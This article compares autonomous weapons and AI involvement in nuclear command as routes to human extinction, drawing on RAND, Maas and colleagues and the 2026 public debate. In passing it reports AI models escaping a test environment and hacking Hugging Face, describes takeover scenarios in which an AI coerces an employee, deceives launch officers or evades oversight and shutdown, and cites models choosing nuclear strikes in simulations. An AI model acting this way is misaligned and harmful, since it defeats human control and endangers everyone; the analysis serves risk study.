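# Killer robots and AI-triggered nuclear war compared as routes to human extinction

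## The two scenarios and what it takes to kill everyone

Writers on how artificial intelligence could cause human extinction often discuss two scenarios that involve weapons. In one, familiar from films, armed machines turn on the people who built or command them and go on to kill everyone. In the other, militaries use AI in or near their nuclear forces, and it helps start a war that escalates out of control. Some researchers on catastrophic risk think the nuclear scenario is much more dangerous, because robots would struggle to reach eight billion people, while thousands of nuclear weapons already exist. Others reply that neither scenario would kill everyone, or that an AI already in control could use any weapon and take as long as it needed.

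Comparing the scenarios requires distinguishing how likely a catastrophe is from how likely it would be to kill everyone if it happened. Public argument tends to conflate these probabilities.

### The debate of autumn 2026

The question is decades old, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 110 million views a day later (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026) and more than 150 million the day after that (Forlini, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, 2026).

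Other researchers had left the labs with similar warnings. Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. This one stood out for its audience and because a senior colleague publicly endorsed its claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of extinction within a decade above one in ten. The public was already nervous. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models (Michael Klare, *How AI Could Kill Us All*, 2026).

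People then asked for different kinds of detail. Forlini wanted evidence about the companies, such as projects that a regulator could shut down, emails, and occasions when managers had ignored a warning. Other journalists wanted the mechanism. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" Three weeks after the resignation, Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the answer "has remained vague". Coxon more or less agreed, writing that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quoted that remark before listing several scenarios. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the arguments as "sci-fi".

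In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh ranked five scenarios from vaguest to most precise and argued that this order also ran from least to most probable. The first was the claim that no human could foresee what a superior intelligence would do. Nuclear miscalculation came fourth, according to the Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, so Walsh considers it more probable than an engineered pandemic.

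The insiders did not have any particular weapon in mind, which is partly why their warning causes confusion. According to NDTV, Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising once AI systems improve their own successors. That worry is broader than the drone or missile someone might picture on hearing "AI could kill everyone".

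### Armed machines, and three fears with one name

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are older than modern AI. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace "fire and forget" weapons back to the torpedoes of the Second World War that homed in on sound. Dozens of navies have for years used automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles as a last defence. A 2017 survey they cite found 49 deployed systems that could select and engage targets without an operator. More recent cases are harder to confirm. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya with no person directing it. For drones in Ukraine, Maas and colleagues could not establish whether anyone had switched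 on the autonomous mode.

The machine gun that killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 reportedly used AI to correct for a signal delay of more than a second and a half, which let the operator hit a moving target from over 1,000 miles away. AI made the weapon deadlier, but it was not autonomous under this definition because a person chose the target and fired. Whether a drone swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, is autonomous also depends on who picks the targets.

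The phrase "killer robots" covers three separate fears, and they call for different evidence.

The most ordinary possibility is that people will use autonomous weapons to kill other people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments give AI control of fleets of tens of millions of drones and program red lines into them. A border violation sets off an automatic counterattack, the counterattack crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and leaders who want to stop find that backing down looks weak. Almost everyone dies, even though every drone follows its programming.

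In a machine revolt, by contrast, the weapons attack their own side. A large-scale revolt would require many machines to go wrong at once. They might share a software fault, an intruder might seize control of the fleet, or an AI system running it might pursue an aim its owners never gave it. Briefly's *Will AI really destroy humanity?* quotes a 2021 statement by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for international limits on autonomous weapons, that this science-fiction idea was unlikely to come true in the coming decades, if ever. The article also reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell expects real killer robots to be small and to fly in swarms, unlike the walking android.

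A takeover by a general AI, one that can handle more or less any task a person can, need not involve armed machines. It is defined by loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule the system. The definition leaves open whether and how the system then kills them. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, a system that produces social media content bribes and frightens an employee of an AI company into handing over a more capable program. A war follows, and the humans allied with the AI win. Much later, when robots can run the economy unaided, the AI systems consume the living world, including people, as raw material. Weapons matter even less in their scenario for accidental extinction, in which machine industry crowds out farming and most people starve.

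Films have helped blur the distinction between the two scenarios. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war and then builds machines to hunt the survivors, so a single plot combines a takeover, a nuclear exchange and a robot army. In *We Cannot Trust AI With Control Of Our Bombs*, Klare contrasts such stories with a less dramatic possibility, that AI-controlled robots in a future war will follow orders and the fighting will go nuclear anyway.

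### AI and nuclear forces

In the nuclear scenario, an AI can help cause a nuclear war without having the goal of killing anyone. During a crisis between two nuclear powers, an AI system gives one side false information about what the other is doing, speeds up the conventional fighting until nobody can follow it, or helps a third party break into a military network. A leader concludes that an attack has begun and orders a launch. The other side detects the incoming missiles and fires back. This is unintended escalation, in which a war grows without anyone having chosen that outcome on correct information.

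Nuclear command and control stands between the false picture and the launch. It is the system a state uses to order the use of its nuclear weapons and to keep anyone else from using them. Its sensors are mainly satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that track the missiles in flight. Its communications carry warnings to leaders and orders to submarines, bomber bases and missile silos. Its procedures determine who may give the order, how the crew receiving it checks that it is genuine, and how many people must act together before a weapon can fire. People work at every stage, from the duty officer who judges whether an alarm is real to the head of state who decides whether to launch and the crew that turns the keys.

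A nuclear command system must launch weapons reliably when properly ordered, even during an attack, and must never launch them without a proper order. Extra checks help prevent accidental or unauthorized launches but can interfere with authorized ones. This conflict is worst under launch on warning, the practice of firing on signs of an incoming attack before it lands. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine can take much less, which leaves only minutes for detection, assessment and a decision.

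Klare's *The US has entered an "arms-race with AI"* describes how, after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and other leaders adopted guidelines that gave senior officials, and not only the military, a role in any launch decision. The equivalent rule for AI, known as a human in the loop, requires a person to approve an action before a machine carries it out. This stops a machine from launching alone, but does much less to stop a person from approving a launch based on wrong information.

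That is why the scenario includes AI *near* nuclear forces as well as inside them. Biddle gives an example from the spring of 2026. According to CNN, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. No AI was controlling a warhead or an early-warning radar, yet two nuclear powers had moved closer to a fight. Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would also have required an interception, a Chinese military response, escalation to nuclear use and a failure to stop there. The war would then have had to kill everyone, which is a different kind of step from the others.

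### Extinction and global catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human being, or of so many that the survivors cannot sustain a population. Global catastrophe is defined more loosely, as a disaster that kills at least millions of people across several regions, and the threshold varies by author. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another that starts at a tenth of the world's population. Maas and colleagues use one million deaths. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would be thousands of times deadlier than the smallest one that meets their definition.

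The gap between the two ideas is wide because people are numerous, live almost everywhere and adapt. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 83 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany, and one that killed 99.9 per cent would leave 8 million. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, yet the survivors' descendants number in the tens of millions today.

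The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill, because they would tend to be the people farthest from the initial targets, on islands, in mountains or in the far south, or people with stored food and some means of protecting themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. It would also have to overcome people's ability to work out what is happening and respond. A weapon that is very effective at destroying cities may be poor at all of these tasks.

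Loose wording hides the difference between extinction and other disasters. Axios noted that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation, or a loss of control over society, to others. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, backing Coxon, referred to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), whereas Hubinger had written of killing all humans. Even Critch and Tsimerman count scenarios in which "almost all" people die, some of which would not be extinctions by the definition above.

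*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), an article in Scientific American, describes a stricter test. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the research organisation RAND looked for ways in which AI could cause human extinction, and did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as enough. They considered only whether an AI could succeed if it tried.

### Two factors

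The RAND team's question covers half of what a comparison needs. The whole of it fits in one line:

**extinction risk from a route = chance that the event happens × chance that it kills everyone if it does**

Here *p* is the first factor, taken over some fixed period such as a century, and *q* is the second. An argument that AI makes nuclear war more likely is about *p*, while an argument that people in the southern hemisphere would survive such a war is only about *q*.

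The more likely of two routes can carry the lower extinction risk. Suppose a hypothetical Route A has a 10 per cent chance of happening this century and, if it happens, a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Its extinction risk is 0.10 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Route B has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, but a one in 20 chance of killing everyone if it does. Its extinction risk is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which is five times Route A's even though Route A is ten times more likely to happen.

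Route A could still be the greater worry in other respects. If, when they fall short of extinction, Route A kills two billion people and Route B kills ten million, then the expected deaths over the century are about 200 million for Route A and a little over four million for Route B. A government could reasonably spend most of its effort on Route A. Someone who calls one route "more dangerous" may mean that it is more likely to happen, that it would kill more people on average, or that it is more likely to end the species, and these rankings may differ.

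The formula is easy to misuse, mostly by defining the event carelessly. In another example with made-up numbers, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war this century, a one-in-four chance that such use grows into an all-out exchange, and a one-in-500 chance that an all-out exchange kills everyone. If the event is the all-out exchange, *p* is 5 per cent and *q* is one in 500, while if it is any nuclear use, *p* is 20 per cent and *q* is one in 2,000. Both give a risk of one in 10,000. A writer who combines *p* for any nuclear use with *q* for an all-out exchange gets a risk four times too high, which is an easy mistake to make when the two figures come from different experts.

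The routes can also overlap. If an AI that nobody can overrule fires nuclear missiles, the deaths could be counted under either nuclear war or takeover, and a careless count would include them twice. Critch and Tsimerman avoid this by assigning each scenario to the first category in their list that fits. The comparison here uses only who controlled the missiles at launch, so a war that AI helped to start but people fight belongs to the nuclear route, while missiles fired by an AI that people can no longer correct belong to the takeover route.

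The answer matters for *q* because it could affect whether anyone tries to kill the survivors. The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that people commonly assume a small human population would survive a global nuclear war, and adds that a determined AI could find a way to "mop up the stragglers". After a war between states, there may be no one left with both the desire and the means to do so.

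## The view that AI is most dangerous near nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues make the fullest case for ranking the nuclear scenario first. In a 2023 chapter, they ask whether military AI could cause or contribute to a global catastrophe. They assess the two applications that researchers had discussed most, autonomous weapons and AI in or around nuclear forces, against a threshold of one million deaths. Autonomous weapons worry them, but they doubt that such weapons could reach the threshold in the near term, because of the cost and the number of machines an attacker would need. They argue that AI joined to nuclear weapons has "a significantly higher GCR [global catastrophic risk] potential".

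Maas, Matteucci and Cooke judge drone swarms partly by comparing them with other weapons. A government that wants to kill on a vast scale has better means, and in the abstract of an online draft they call swarms "still uncompetitive with extant systems for mass destruction". In the published chapter, they cite the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks a swarm could do as much damage as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but less than most other nuclear weapons. Militaries would therefore probably use swarms to supplement their nuclear deterrents rather than replace them.

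### Leverage

A drone has to carry its own weapon. If each small drone kills one person, killing a million people takes a million successful drones, plus the factories to build them and a way to get them to their targets. Bigger bombs would let each drone kill more people, but Maas and colleagues point out that the supply of bombs then becomes the bottleneck. Better AI helps a swarm find people but does not increase the amount of explosive it carries.

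States have already built nuclear warheads, mounted them on missiles and trained the crews, so an AI system can contribute to enormous destruction without supplying any of the destructive power itself. It could do so through a small mistake, such as a false report, or by leaving a leader three fewer minutes to think. US planners estimated that their 1955 nuclear war plan would kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union. The 1962 plan, which used the whole US arsenal, would have killed about 285 million in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths once fallout on neutral and allied countries was included. Those figures predate research on how smoke from burning cities might affect the climate.

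On this view, AI is most dangerous where a small error can release a large destructive force that others have already assembled. Maas and colleagues therefore locate the danger where new military AI meets "existing arsenals and command infrastructures".

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) presents a more general version of this view. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for a state of affairs that may not itself destroy humanity but makes some other catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them towards using weapons of mass destruction or inventing worse ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that AI already in use can be a risk factor too, without being as generally capable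 as a person.

In the two-factor formula, AI of this kind raises *p* for nuclear war and leaves *q* roughly unchanged, so the extinction risk it adds is the increase in *p* multiplied by *q*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an all-out nuclear war this century were 5 per cent without AI and 6 per cent with it. AI would then account for only one percentage point, because the other five come from a danger that has existed since the Cold War.

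### Four kinds of escalation

Maas and colleagues use a typology by the security scholar James Johnson to explain how AI could produce such an increase. The typology separates one deliberate path to nuclear war from three unintended ones.

The deliberate path is intentional escalation, in which a state knowingly takes a step towards nuclear war because it expects to gain by it. For example, a country's underwater drones might appear to have found all of a rival's missile submarines. Its leaders might then conclude that they can destroy the rival's command and weapons before it can retaliate, and strike first. This could happen even if the AI works as its designers hoped.

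Inadvertent escalation is a decision to use nuclear weapons based on wrong information. Russia had a scare of this type in 1995, without any AI. The Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t* describes how the Olenegorsk radar station reported a missile attack off the coast of Norway. Russia put its strategic forces on high alert, and President Boris Yeltsin received the briefcase used to order a launch. Yeltsin suspected a mistake and did nothing, and the object turned out to be a scientific rocket.

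In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two nuclear powers against each other by interfering with one side's command systems. For example, hackers working for a smaller state might plant false missile tracks in a warning network during a crisis, and the victim might blame its main enemy.

Accidental escalation differs from inadvertent escalation in that nobody makes a deliberate, properly informed decision to launch. Instead, machine faults, human error and organisational habits combine to cause a launch. This could have happened with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a semi-automatic Soviet launch system that officers could switch on in a crisis. It was configured to fire the Soviet arsenal if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A faulty sensor and a broken communications link at the same time might have met both conditions, leaving the system's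 few human operators as the last check.

Requiring a human in the loop helps most against accidents of this sort and much less in the other three cases. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the rule necessary but "insufficient" and adds that the nuclear powers have not agreed on how to define it and have no way to hold one another to it.

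### Six routes from AI to nuclear war

The most direct of the six routes that Maas and colleagues describe is automated decision-making. An AI system could have authority to launch, or it could draw up the target list after a human orders a launch, with nobody checking it. Either arrangement would bring new risks of false alarms and accidents. Few governments seem interested. Some American commentators have called for an AI version of Dead Hand, but senior US defence officials have rejected the idea, and Chinese programmes do not appear to be aiming for it. The chapter also mentions a technical obstacle, the shortage of reliable images for training a system to recognise targets such as mobile missile launchers. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the political reluctance is more reassuring than the technical obstacle.

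Even if people keep every launch decision, leaders will have less time to find out what is happening if AI speeds up the fighting, which makes both inadvertent and accidental escalation more likely. AI may have this effect without being in service, because a government that believes its rival has a very fast system may rush its own decisions for fear of being too late.

The third route runs through systems at the edge of the nuclear force, such as electricity grids, the computers that give access to intelligence, and the vehicles and aircraft that carry warheads. A military could ban AI from nuclear command and still use it in all of these. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how a cyberattack on energy infrastructure could cut the power to AI-based surveillance, leaving commanders without information they were relying on. It also stresses that nuclear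 command has little room for error, whether a false alarm or a missed attack.

AI can also degrade the wider information environment, which is everything leaders and the public see and hear about a crisis. Maas and colleagues cite the researcher Marina Favaro, who groups AI and other technologies by whether they "distort", "compress", "thwart" or "illuminate" that environment. Confusion about a crisis gives outsiders more chances to provoke a catalytic war. It also makes de-escalation harder, because two governments trying to back down together need to agree on at least some facts.

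Cyberattack is a separate route because the attacker uses AI against nuclear command, which may itself contain no AI. The intruder might cause an unauthorised launch, or the victim might misread the intrusion. Victims often cannot tell quickly who attacked them or what the attacker intended, and an operation against conventional forces may look like an attempt to disable nuclear ones. This confusion is more likely in China, which has missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, than in Britain, which keeps its nuclear weapons only at sea, under a command system that supports no conventional operations.

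When Maas and colleagues wrote, they knew of no state that was systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. The tools have since become much stronger. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so, according to Klare, while OpenAI was using them in complex cyberattacks meant to expose weaknesses in highly secure systems.

The last and broadest route is through strategic stability. Deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack, and submarines provide much of that confidence because they are hard to find. If cheap autonomous drones could follow them, the country with the drones might be tempted to strike first, and the country with the submarines might fire early for fear of such a strike. Drones that only keep watch near missile bases could have the same effect if the defender thinks they are scouting for an attack.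 States also rush unsafe systems into service because they expect their rivals to do so, a hazard that former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig has called "technology roulette".

A drone can be dangerous because of what it hits. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could attack sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Neither country used a nuclear weapon, so the case shows that such attacks can happen but not that they lead to nuclear retaliation. Still, a small number of drones, far too few to reach Maas and colleagues' threshold by themselves, could cause much greater destruction by provoking a nuclear strike.

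Maas and colleagues do not estimate how much each route adds to the chance of war. They expect the answer to vary with how quickly a country's forces are set up to fire, how old and vulnerable its command systems are, and how willing its government is to install AI early. Talks between rivals can lower the risk, and luck will play a part. AI is also arriving while nuclear states are rearming and arms control agreements are under strain, conditions that would raise *p* even if militaries used no AI.

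### How much the ranking covers

If autonomous weapons cannot kill a million people, the threshold used in the ranking, they cannot kill 8.3 billion, so that half of the argument also applies to extinction. The nuclear half does not necessarily apply, because a war could far exceed the threshold and still leave most people alive. Maas and colleagues recognise this gap. They cite analyses in which humanity survives even a war that kills over 90 per cent of people, and they remark that, for many common moral views, the distinction between such a disaster and an existential one is "relatively moot". That is fair when deciding whether to prevent a nuclear war, but it does not help determine which route is more likely to cause human extinction.

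The threshold also requires deaths in several regions of the world, so a government's use of autonomous weapons to massacre millions of its own citizens would not qualify. Maas and colleagues list mass internal repression and genocide among the cases that need more study.

Another limit is that people choose the targets, or at least start the attack, in nearly all of the chapter's scenarios. It covers terrorists who buy drones or hijack a fleet, perhaps to spread a chemical or biological agent or to attack a shipping canal that the world economy depends on, and states that attack with massed swarms. The chapter hardly mentions a machine revolt, apart from a brief reference to earlier work on command errors in autonomous armies. Maas and colleagues also set aside artificial general intelligence, though they note that it could be especially dangerous in a military setting. Their conclusion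 that killer robots rank below nuclear AI therefore applies to robots used by human attackers over the next decade or so, and it leaves open how either compares with an AI takeover.

### The argument in 2026

Maas and colleagues had compared AI near nuclear weapons with drone swarms, but by the autumn of 2026 the writers who responded to Coxon's resignation were mostly comparing it with superintelligence.

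In the usual stories about rogue AI, it helps create a new bioweapon, or thousands of AI agents hack all vital infrastructure at once. Biddle, who draws the contrast most sharply, argues that these stories are "fuzzy" on the details, whereas the false report about a Chinese ship was a real event involving two nuclear powers. Biddle also objects to reading malice into the break-ins at the AI companies, comparing them to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it. On this view, the public is right to ask whether AI could end humanity, but it is asking the wrong institutions and should be asking the Pentagon.

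This argument has some merit, because a mechanism that has partly operated is better evidence than one that nobody can describe. But the ship incident covered only the first steps towards a war. A scenario may also be hard to describe for reasons that have little to do with its probability, for example if the threat came from a system more capable than the people trying to predict it.

Klare's support for the ranking is less clear. In 2023, in The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War*, Klare described "robot generals", automated systems that issue battlefield orders, and feared that they might gain control of American nuclear weapons and start a war that ended humanity. This scenario is close to the first of Maas and colleagues' six routes. A year later, Klare (2024) also worried about drones, asking readers to imagine a world in which armed drones controlled people. In *How AI Could Kill Us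 All*, Klare discusses superintelligent AI that would pursue its own interests and owe "zero loyalty" to its makers. Together, these articles treat nuclear war, armed machines and an AI takeover as parts of one problem, the transfer of military and other power to systems that people may not be able to control.

Slovic and Lin (2026) give the most careful of the 2026 versions in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They make the narrower claim that present AI systems are enough to start a nuclear war. "AI need not launch a weapon, recommend a strike, or intend harm," they write. It only has to shape what leaders see during a crisis, when people already find it hard to grasp what a nuclear war would mean. Even accurate information can mislead without context, so they do not expect better AI to remove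 the danger. They call for institutional rules that protect leaders from their own worst impulses.

This is a strong argument that the nuclear route requires fewer new inventions. The weapons, the AI and fallible leaders already exist, whereas a takeover requires a kind of system that nobody has yet built. That difference does not by itself make nuclear war more probable, because a nuclear war also requires a crisis, a misreading, an order to fire and a failure to stop, and these have never all occurred together since 1945. Slovic and Lin list changes in the climate, ruined agriculture, mass displacement and starvation, and the collapse of health care around the world as consequences, but they do not say that everyone would die.

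## The view that nuclear escalation is overrated as a route to extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon concluded that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if AI started it. Their objection concerns *q*, the chance that a war kills everyone. A year later the strategist Peter W. Singer argued that people worry too much about AI launching nuclear weapons, an objection that concerns *p*, the chance that AI causes a nuclear war.

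### How RAND tested the idea

The RAND team tested the hypothesis that "No scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". In Vermeer's summary, people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed for AI to wipe them out with any tools it might have. A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so the team tried to construct one. It examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, three dangers that people often call existential.

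Vermeer contrasts this scenario method with forecasting. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, and the team doubted that such numbers help anyone make policy. Critics can at least check a scenario built from physical quantities, such as tonnes of gas or numbers of warheads. But the method produces only a judgement about which dangers could cause extinction, not a probability.

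### Nuclear weapons

Vermeer assumes a hypothetical AI that can launch all of the roughly 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. The blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter (years of cooling that soot from burning cities could cause) would still most likely leave survivors. There are nearly 700,000 people for every warhead, and many of them live far from any city. The warheads are also too few to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

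That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Humans depend on harvests, so a nuclear war could drive them extinct even if it were much milder than one of the worst events in the history of life.

The team also looked at how AI might bring about nuclear use, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways. A government might put AI into the decision chain. An AI might deceive the people who hold launch authority, with "soft" disinformation about an adversary's intentions or "hard" disinformation such as manipulated sensor data. Or, if nuclear safeguards weakened in future, an AI might take control without permission, probably through computer networks. The team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

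The RAND report does not rule out AI causing a nuclear war. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such threats, points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. They fall short of extinction only because, in the report's words, "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk". RAND's reassurance is therefore mostly about *q*, the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction, and gives governments no reason to worry less about *p*, the chance that AI would cause such a war.

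### Pathogens and greenhouse gases

Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only a few thousand, a disease would have to spare about one person in a million. The team decided that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to that death rate, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. The report's conclusion is more tentative than that of Vermeer's article. According to The Sociable, the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

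Ordinary climate change did not qualify as an extinction threat, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But industry can also make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. This was the surest way of killing everyone, but also the one in which AI had the least obvious role. The team called it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

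RAND thus ranks nuclear war below pathogens, the reverse of Toby Walsh's order. The rankings do not conflict, because Walsh ranked scenarios by probability, while RAND asked which could kill everyone.

### The four capabilities

The RAND team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control of the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
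- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any of the four would fail. This is a problem for the view that unintended nuclear war is the most likely route to extinction, because nobody in such a war has the first of the four, the aim of wiping out humanity. Vermeer writes that none of the team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident".

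The argument works only if the initial attack leaves survivors. If a war could make the planet uninhabitable, it would not matter what anyone had intended or whether the AI was still running afterwards. The greenhouse gas scenario comes close to this. The Sociable's list of minimum requirements for that scenario leaves out survival without human maintainers, presumably because the gases would keep heating the planet unaided. The argument therefore depends on the physical finding that a nuclear war would leave survivors, and the four capabilities cannot be used as separate evidence for that finding.

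RAND also discusses robots under the fourth capability. In one pathogen scenario, an AI sprays a virus from drones, but the power supply and data centres it depends on would almost certainly fail once enough people had died. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed the people who run the grid and make its chips would be relying on untested skills to survive, so it would have reason to wait until it had rebuilt the whole supply chain for itself. An AI that cared only about extinction might accept that risk, but it would still have to survive long enough to kill everyone. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, concludes that such an AI would want humanoid robots to operate human machinery, not to serve as weapons, and that chip factories would be the main difficulty.

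The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Axios cites, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Much of this overlaps with the second and third items on RAND's list. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, and the break-in at Hugging Face suggests that AI systems are improving in some of these areas. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four capabilities on RAND's list, perhaps without meaning to.

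RAND did not study a robot army as a separate route to extinction, so its report doesn't show whether armed machines or nuclear weapons are the greater risk. A later RAND publication, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, with Vermeer as a co-author), describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Despite its name, the exercise was about what a government should do and did not address whether robots could exterminate people.

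Still, RAND's reasons for doubting that nuclear war would cause extinction would also apply to armed machines. Drones, too, would have to reach billions of people scattered across the continents. RAND's work therefore suggests that nuclear war is a smaller extinction risk, without showing that killer robots are a greater one. It also does not affect the ranking by Maas and colleagues, which used a far lower threshold than extinction.

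### One war, or the first of several disasters

The weak point in RAND's nuclear finding is that it considers only a single catastrophe. The team acknowledged that a much smaller population with no functioning society would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived a nuclear war to rebuild. It also thought that a capable attacker might combine methods. An engineered pathogen might not need to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the places where people had survived.

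States could bring about a similar combination without intending to. One commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that nuclear war poses little direct risk of extinction but thinks the post understates what might follow. A war that wrecked the nuclear powers could end international cooperation and lead to the release of other weapons, including biological ones, while disrupting the defences against them.

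These indirect paths could matter more than the direct one. As a made-up example, suppose a war has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone directly. Suppose it also has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the survivors so weak that some later disaster has a one-in-20 chance of killing them all. The indirect path then adds a risk of one in 200, five times the direct risk. Nobody knows the real figures, but a study of the blasts, fallout and soot from one war covers only part of *q*.

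Future arsenals might also be larger. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, another forum post, makes its claim only about present-day risks, a limit agreed after comments from readers. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons during the Cold War, about six times as many as now, and could build that many again. Estimates of how badly even today's arsenals would damage harvests depend on climate models that researchers still dispute.

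RAND's method has a more general problem, which the Existential Risk Observatory points out. If three capable people try to describe an extinction and fail, that is some evidence that it would be hard to bring about, but they may have missed a way of doing it. The Observatory adds that an AI already in control would not have to kill everyone at once.

More recent research has also received gloomier headlines. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported on a Lancet study of threats to humanity this century, and Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) covered the same study. Common Dreams' summary says that both dangers have a low likelihood but would cause "an apocalypse on humanity" if they came about. The low likelihood refers to *p*. An apocalypse could still leave millions of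 people alive, so the word does not contradict RAND on *q*.

Vermeer is still concerned about nuclear weapons, and lists reducing their number first among ways to improve humanity's chances, ahead of restricting the dangerous gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, however, on the grounds that people care a great deal about its benefits and that the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

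### Singer's case that leaders will keep the decision

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, attacks a different part of the argument. Singer works at the think tank New America and is not the ethicist of the same name. The essay, published online by AI Frontiers, begins with a King's College London study in which language models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the paper on that study, reports that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini in particular discussed nuclear weapons in purely instrumental terms, with little sign of the taboo that restrains people. It also found that models crossed the threshold to strategic nuclear attack far more rarely, so the 95 per cent figure does not measure how often they chose all-out war.

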